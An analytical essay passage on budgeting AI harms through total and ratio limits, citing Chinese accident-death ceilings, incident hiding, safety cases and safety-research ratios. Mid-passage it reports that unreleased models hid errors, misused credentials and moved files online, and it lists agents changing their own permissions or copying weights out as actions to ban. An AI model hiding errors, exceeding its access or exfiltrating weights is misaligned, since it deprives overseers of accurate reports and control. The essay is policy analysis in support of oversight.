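The best objection to a total limit is that it can stop a safer system from replacing a more dangerous one. Suppose human staff handle 50 million tasks a year and cause 5 serious incidents per million, or 250 in all. Agents would cause only 1 per million, so there would be 50 incidents if they did all the work. But a limit of 10 agent-caused incidents a year would let them do only 10 million tasks. Staff would do the other 40 million and cause 200 incidents, bringing the total to 210, which is 160 more than if agents did everything.

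The mistake was to count only the agents' harm. A regulator could instead limit the total from staff and agents together, for example to 100 incidents. To meet that limit, the company would have to give at least 37.5 million tasks to agents, so the rule would encourage it to use the safer system. The limit would also cover any extra tasks the company takes on because agents are cheap. If the workload grew to 250 million tasks and agents did them all, they would cause 250 incidents, as many as the staff had caused before.

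A combined limit requires a reliable count of the harm that people cause, which many companies don't have. It also treats all incidents as equal, even though agents may make fewer mistakes than people but make them all on the same day. Where that could be disastrous, the regulator should keep a separate limit on the agents, at least over short periods.

### When officials had a ceiling on deaths

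Total limits also give people a reason to hide harm. For example, in 2004 China's government gave each province ceilings for several categories of accidental death, and officials in a province that exceeded a ceiling would find it harder to get promoted. Econlife's *A Safety Incentive That Creates Unintended Consequences* (2015) reports that officials in 20 provinces worked under a rule called "no safety, no promotion" and that the programme aimed to cut accidental deaths by 2.5% a year. If economic activity grew by 8% a year, deaths per unit of activity would have to fall by almost 10% a year to meet that goal.

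*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category. Without manipulation, a province with a ceiling of 1,000 deaths should be about as likely to report 1,005 as 995. The break suggests that officials adjusted the figures, perhaps by leaving out deaths or moving them to another category or year.

The programme may also have saved lives. Reported accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives, though part of the larger fall could reflect more hiding of deaths. An earlier study, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015), found that workers at politically connected firms died at two to three times the rate of workers at other firms. This link was weaker where safety regulators' promotions depended on meeting targets. That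 is some evidence that the incentives made regulators stricter with well-connected firms, although hidden deaths could also explain part of this result.

Fisman and Wang also checked whether officials inflated death counts to keep their ceiling high, since a province with fewer deaths tended to get a lower ceiling the next year. They found no sign of this. An AI developer might be more tempted, because it could easily report some trivial incidents as serious.

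AI developers are in much the same position as the provincial officials, because the public often depends on them to report their own failures. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes six cases that OpenAI disclosed, in which unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online, among other things. If each disclosure counted against a strict budget, OpenAI would have less reason to look for such cases and publish them.

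Developers can meet either a total limit or a ratio limit by hiding incidents. Hiding is probably more tempting under a total limit, because a developer under a ratio limit can also comply by adding tasks. The tuna fleets dealt with hidden incidents by putting an observer on every large vessel. For AI agents, auditors could compare a developer's incident count with customers' complaints and insurance claims.

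The penalty for hiding an incident also has to be large enough that hiding it costs a developer more, on average, than reporting it. If exceeding the limit costs $10 million and auditors discover one in five hidden incidents, the total penalty for a hidden incident they discover should be more than $50 million.

### Harms too rare to count

A budget based on past incidents can't protect against a catastrophe that must not happen even once, or show that one is unlikely. Directly proving that the chance is below one in a million per year would take about 3 million years without a catastrophe. Directly proving that an aircraft system meets the aviation threshold of one in a billion per flight hour would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, so engineers have to combine tests of individual parts with calculations.

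AI developers are trying to make similar arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risk, but acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

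For now, developers often state the estimates in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes one kind of severe, undetected flaw in its models' goals as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known flaws as "low". These words may honestly describe uncertain judgments, but nobody can add them up. Ten independent "very unlikely" risks have a combined chance of almost 10% if the phrase means 1%, but 0.1% if it means 0.01%. A developer that wants to budget for such risks has to give at least a range of numbers.

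Koessler and colleagues consider current risk estimates too unreliable to determine decisions, but recommend using them to help set capability thresholds, which developers can test more easily. OpenAI applied such a threshold in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* explains that the company required stronger safeguards because its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A capability threshold works without an estimate of how often attacks will happen, but it doesn't limit how many people use the model once the safeguards are in place.

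The simplest protection is to ban certain actions. A company could forbid its agents to order synthetic DNA, change their own permissions or copy a model's weights to an outside server. A ban is a total limit of zero, so it has no allowance to renew and doesn't loosen as the fleet grows. It also doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of disaster. However, a ban covers only dangers that someone has thought of, and agents may cause the same harm through a series of permitted actions. Bans therefore work best together with limits on how long agents can act without review.

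### When the balance itself matters

A ratio is the right measure when safety depends on the balance between two activities. Suppose developers can handle more capable AI only if safety research keeps up. Let c be the amount of capability research and s the amount of safety research by the time a dangerous level of AI arrives, and suppose the outcome is good if

s ≥ c/k

where k is how much capability research one unit of safety research can support. If both kinds of research double, nothing changes. A fixed amount of safety research might be ample for a small industry and hopeless for a large one, so a target for s alone would say little about the outcome.

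In this model, a project can help even if it advances capabilities. If the world does 3 units of safety research for every 97 units of capability research, the ratio of safety to capability is about 3.1%. A project that adds one unit of each raises the ratio to 4.1%.

A required minimum for s/c also avoids the main problem with California's fuel standard, because more capability research makes the minimum harder to meet, just as adding robotaxis requires more supervisors. A developer can also comply by slowing down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety measures could keep up with development.

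But the model assumes that safety researchers can make up for faster progress by working on a larger scale. If some experiments take two years however many people work on them, doubling both kinds of research leaves less time for safety. Improving the ratio may not be enough either. If a good outcome requires s to be 10% of c, a project that raises s from 3.1% to 4.1% of c and brings dangerous AI closer could do more harm than good.

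A quota for safety research is also easy to meet by relabelling other work. Suppose a developer spends $60 million of a $1 billion budget on safety research and $100 million on monitoring its products. If it counts the monitoring as safety research, the reported share rises from 6% to 16%, even though it has hired no additional researchers.
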